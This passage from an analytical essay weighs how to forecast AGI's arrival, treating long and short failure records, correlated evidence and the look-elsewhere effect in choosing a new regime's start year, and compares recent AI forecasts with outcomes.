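AGI is a less extreme case than extinction, because people have set out to build many ambitious technologies. But the forecast depends heavily on which cases a forecaster picks. Sceptics of near-term AGI and their opponents have argued online about how long a new AI method takes to go from obscurity to success. Language models took seven years to go from the first GPT in 2018 to gold-medal mathematics in 2025. But 42 years passed between an early version of backpropagation in 1970 and AlexNet, and 73 between the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943 and AlphaGo's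 defeat of a Go champion in 2016. None of these cases ends in AGI, and they don't support any particular waiting time, but they are evidence against the claim that a wait of seven years, or of 70, is almost impossible.

The count from 1956 is also a single case, since it follows one field with one goal that nobody has reached. And a critic who says nothing resembles deep learning can't also use the failure of the hand-written rules of the 1970s to forecast its prospects, because those rules don't resemble it either.

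Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, arguing that if forecasts are unreliable, nobody can confidently say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments basing policy on forecasts, not to academic forecasting. If they are right, governments shouldn't base policy on either a low forecast that counts from 1956 or a high one that counts from 2012.

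### No arrival in either record

A run of failures can rule out high yearly chances of AGI but not low ones. The table shows the highest yearly chance that is not rejected if a forecaster rejects any that would have given the observed run of failures less than a 5% probability.

| Count from | Years without AGI | Highest yearly chance | Same, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 4.2% | 35% |
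| 2012 | 14 | 19% | 88% |
| 2020 | 6 | 39% | 99% |

The second claim is therefore correct. Fourteen years without AGI are compatible with anything from no chance of AGI within a decade to near certainty. The longer record puts a much lower upper limit on the yearly chance, but it also sets no lower limit, and it barely distinguishes between the values that Davidson takes seriously. Seventy years without AGI are only 1.9 times as likely with a constant yearly chance of 1/1000 as with one of 1/100.

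The old failures are also easier to outweigh than the objection assumes. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the odds of AGI in the next m years, after n failures, are

m / (N + n − 1)

Seventy failures therefore divide the odds by (N + 69)/(N − 1), however far ahead the forecast looks.

| First-trial probability | 70 failures divide the odds by |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 71 |
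| 1/50 | 2.4 |
| 1/100 | 1.7 |
| 1/300 | 1.2 |
| 1/1000 | 1.07 |

For someone at 1/100, evidence would cancel all 70 years of failure if it were 1.7 times as likely when AGI is less than ten years away as when it isn't. At 1/300, a factor of 1.2 would be enough. This fits Davidson's finding that the failure so far is weak evidence for a low forecast.

### The missing link between progress and arrival

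The earlier example of a new regime in 2012 showed that a short record can outweigh a long one if it is more surprising. Suppose a volcano has been quiet for 500 years and then shakes for three weeks. If such tremors come before 60% of eruptions and occur in 2% of quiet periods, they multiply the odds of an eruption by 30.

But volcanologists can estimate those percentages because they have watched other volcanoes erupt. Nobody has watched a field build AGI, so forecasters can't count how often progress like that of the last few years comes shortly before it. The likelihood ratio for recent progress has to come from a model of how progress leads to AGI, and no one has been able to test such a model against a real case.

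Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where a model can make up for a lack of past examples. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. AI has plenty of small successes, but no known relationship connects their number or size to the arrival of AGI.

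Tsvi made the same complaint in the 2025 debate with Abram. Tsvi said that people who expect AGI soon see AI performing many new tasks and infer that it will soon manage truly novel ones, without explaining what justifies the inference. Abram had compared language models with students, saying that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. Abram argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level.

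Tsvi answered that it wouldn't be odd, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Abram conceded that this defeats the argument as stated, but replied that developers had already found two ways past the limits of that text, first by training on people's judgements of answers and then by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Another participant, Mateusz, suggested that each fix would reveal a further shortcoming that nobody had thought of. Abram answered that researchers can keep trying until they have dealt with the last one, and that AI may start helping them before then.

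That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks AGI will never arrive, but it is less useful for a forecast, because the time needed depends on how many shortcomings remain, and neither side can count them.

Doubt about the link weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that if progress tracks closeness to AGI, recent progress is 20 times as likely under a promising new regime as without one, and that if it doesn't, recent progress is equally likely either way. A forecaster who gives the link a 50% chance should use a factor of 10.5, and one who gives it 10% should use 2.9. In the earlier example, where the initial probability of a new regime is 10%, a factor of 2.9 raises the ten-year forecast from 3.7% to 5.3%. By comparison, 70 years of failure lower the forecast of someone who starts at 1/300 from 3.2% to 2.6%. The earlier booms suggest a factor well below 20 even if the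 link holds, so recent progress could raise the forecast by less than this.

A link would not necessarily favour an early date, because recent shortcomings would count as evidence along with recent progress. Davidson warned in 2021 that the framework's near-term forecasts were too high, because the best systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. He added that someone who could measure how far AI still had to go, and how fast it was progressing, might be able to defend a very low forecast.

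### One method and one boom

The third claim fairly warns against counting related results as separate evidence. Larger models raise many test results together, and progress in every field depends on the same investors. If their money ran out, progress would slow in all fields at once.

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much correlated measurements are worth. If every pair has a correlation of r, then n measurements give as precise an average as

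n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, 14 years of progress are worth 1.9 independent years. But the formula never gives more than 1/r, so at this correlation a thousand years under one method would be worth only two.

The older record therefore shrinks even more. If the 56 years before 2012 consisted of two unrelated methods with 28 years each, they would count as 3.9 independent years. The old record would then be about twice as large as the new one, instead of four times as large. This is rough, because the formula applies to averages and the AGI record is a run of identical failures. The hierarchical model described earlier goes further and treats each method as one observation.

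Even when observations are dependent, a single one can be strong evidence. Suppose a blood test is positive in 90% of people with a disease and 1% of people without it. One positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 90. Testing the same sample again adds almost nothing, because whatever caused a false positive the first time would probably cause another, but the first result still counts in full. Fourteen years of deep learning may similarly amount to one observation, and its weight depends on how surprising that observation would be if AGI were far off.

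Dependence between years does matter for the years ahead. If AGI has an independent 2% chance of arriving each year, it has an 18% chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that deep learning is adequate, in which case AGI has a 10% chance each year, and that otherwise it has no chance. The chance in the first year is still 2%, but the chance within ten years is only 13%, because the years are either all favorable or all unfavorable. Davidson's formula accounts for some of this dependence, since all its trials share one unknown chance of success.

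### Choosing the date afterwards

Physicists call the problem behind the fourth claim the look-elsewhere effect. Because of it, a break in a trend has to meet a stricter threshold when the tester has searched for its date. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes the equivalent for a new particle of unknown mass. Physicists who find a bump in their data have to use the chance of a bump that large anywhere in the range, not the lower chance of one at that particular mass.

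The same correction applies to starting years. Suppose a forecaster gives a total of 10% to a new regime having begun in one of k candidate years, and divides it equally among them. The record of progress is 20 times as likely if a regime began in the best-looking year as if none did. If the other years explain the record no better than no new regime does, the average support is

(20 + k − 1) / k

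The table shows the effect of adding candidates. The last column uses the ten-year chances from the earlier example, 13.7% under a new regime and 2.6% without one. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the small effect of the failures on these chances.

| Candidate years | Average support | Probability of a new regime | Probability of the best-looking year | AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
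| 1 | 20 | 69% | 69% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 45% | 41% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 35% | 29% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 24% | 17% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 18% | 9% | 4.6% |

A forecaster who would have accepted any of ten years as the start of the new regime has much weaker evidence than one who named a single year in advance, even though both have seen the same progress.

The penalty is different if several start years explain the record equally well. A forecaster would expect roughly the same rapid progress in the 2020s whether the new regime began in 2012, 2017 or 2020. If those are the only candidates and each has a ratio of 20, the average is still 20 and the probability of a new regime stays at 69%, split into 23% for each year. The forecast hardly depends on which year is right.

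*The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (Bayer and Seljak, 2020) connects the two cases by relating the correction to the size of the range that seemed possible beforehand, divided by the size of the range that remains plausible afterwards. Suppose a forecaster would have accepted a new regime starting in any of the 70 years from 1957 to 2026, and the record narrows this to the 11 years from 2010 to 2020. The correction is 70/11, or about 6, which reduces a factor of 20 to about 3. If only the years since 2000 seemed possible beforehand, the correction is 27/11, which reduces the same factor to about 8.

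The size of the penalty therefore depends on what counts as "elsewhere", and Grosso and colleagues think deciding that takes scientific judgement as well as statistics. Before physicists found the Higgs boson, an earlier experiment had excluded the lower masses with 95% confidence. Grosso and colleagues would still include those masses in the search range, because most physicists would have wanted to announce a strong signal there. By the same test, a forecaster who would have announced a new regime for expert systems in 1980 should include that year, even though expert systems did not lead to AGI.

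Considering several measures, like considering several dates, raises the chance of finding a false bend. Someone who would have accepted a bend in compute, benchmark scores or revenue has considered three measures, and some methods of finding bends are unreliable even with one, as the 38% false-alarm rate for the benchmark scale showed. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that most people date the scaling era from 2019 "sort of arbitrarily".

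A forecaster who asks every year whether a new regime has begun also risks a false alarm each time, a problem Grosso and colleagues call the "look-elsewhen" effect. One remedy is to write down both hypotheses in advance and update a likelihood ratio as each year's evidence comes in. If no new regime has begun, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the forecaster checks. Forecasters can start doing this now for the next claimed regime, but it is too late for the one dated to 2012.

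### Eighteen months of forecasts that were mostly too low

The objection is partly advice to discount recent trends, and forecasters have tested that advice. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI predictions in October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

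| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
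| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematics result also weakens part of Tsvi's case, which rested on AI's poor performance on truly novel tasks.

Todd's explanation of his own errors bears on how much to discount. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would continue on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, so his forecasts were often about halfway between the two. This is an informal version of partial pooling, with the old trend getting about half the weight. The faster trend continued, and the forecasts were too low. Part of the error came from misreading the scale of some benchmarks, on which a rise from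 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In 2022, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

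But forecasters haven't always erred in this direction. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* judged the median forecasts in one survey mostly good. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

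Todd's results are good evidence against automatically expecting a recent AI trend to slow down over the next year or two, but weaker evidence about the next ten years. Todd's scoring covers a single eighteen-month episode, and the same few models produced most of the surprises, so the objection's third claim applies to it as well.

None of the scored forecasts was about AGI, either. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who then predicts that aliens will land within a year. The record is no reason to believe the new prediction, because the two subjects are too different. Benchmark scores are much closer to AGI than elections are to aliens, but nobody has measured how well skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting AGI.

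One of Todd's own results shows why this matters. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, although AI's test scores rose far faster than some of them expected. Fast progress on tests can therefore go together with slow progress on something else that AGI would be expected to affect.

### Wider uncertainty, but not a return to 1956

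If the objection succeeds, forecasters should be less sure of the chance of AGI under deep learning, but that doesn't necessarily make AGI less likely. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 1/300 is the right first-trial probability, while another gives equal initial weight to 1/3000, 1/300 and 1/30. The second forecaster adjusts those weights according to the failures each method counts. The table shows their forecasts for the ten years after 2026.

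| How failures count | 1/300 only | 1/3000, 1/300 or 1/30 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 1956 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Earlier failures at half weight | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Only those since 2012 | 3.1% | 6.1% |

With a restart in 2012, the wider range nearly doubles the forecast, because 14 failures do little to rule out the optimistic value. Counting from 1956 removes most of that effect, but it assumes that failures under the old methods are fully informative about deep learning. None of the four claims supports that assumption, and the first counts against it. The value of 1/30 is also higher than Davidson thinks anyone could easily justify, so the 6.1% depends on giving weight to a value he would mostly exclude.

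The objection gives good reasons to put some weight on the failures before 2012. Partial pooling suits a new regime with no close parallels and no arrivals, and the date penalty means keeping some weight on the view that no new regime began. Both adjustments lower a forecast that fully restarts the count in 2012. But a forecaster who returns fully to the count from 1956 has to believe that deep learning is no different from what came before, and 14 years is too small a sample to establish that either.
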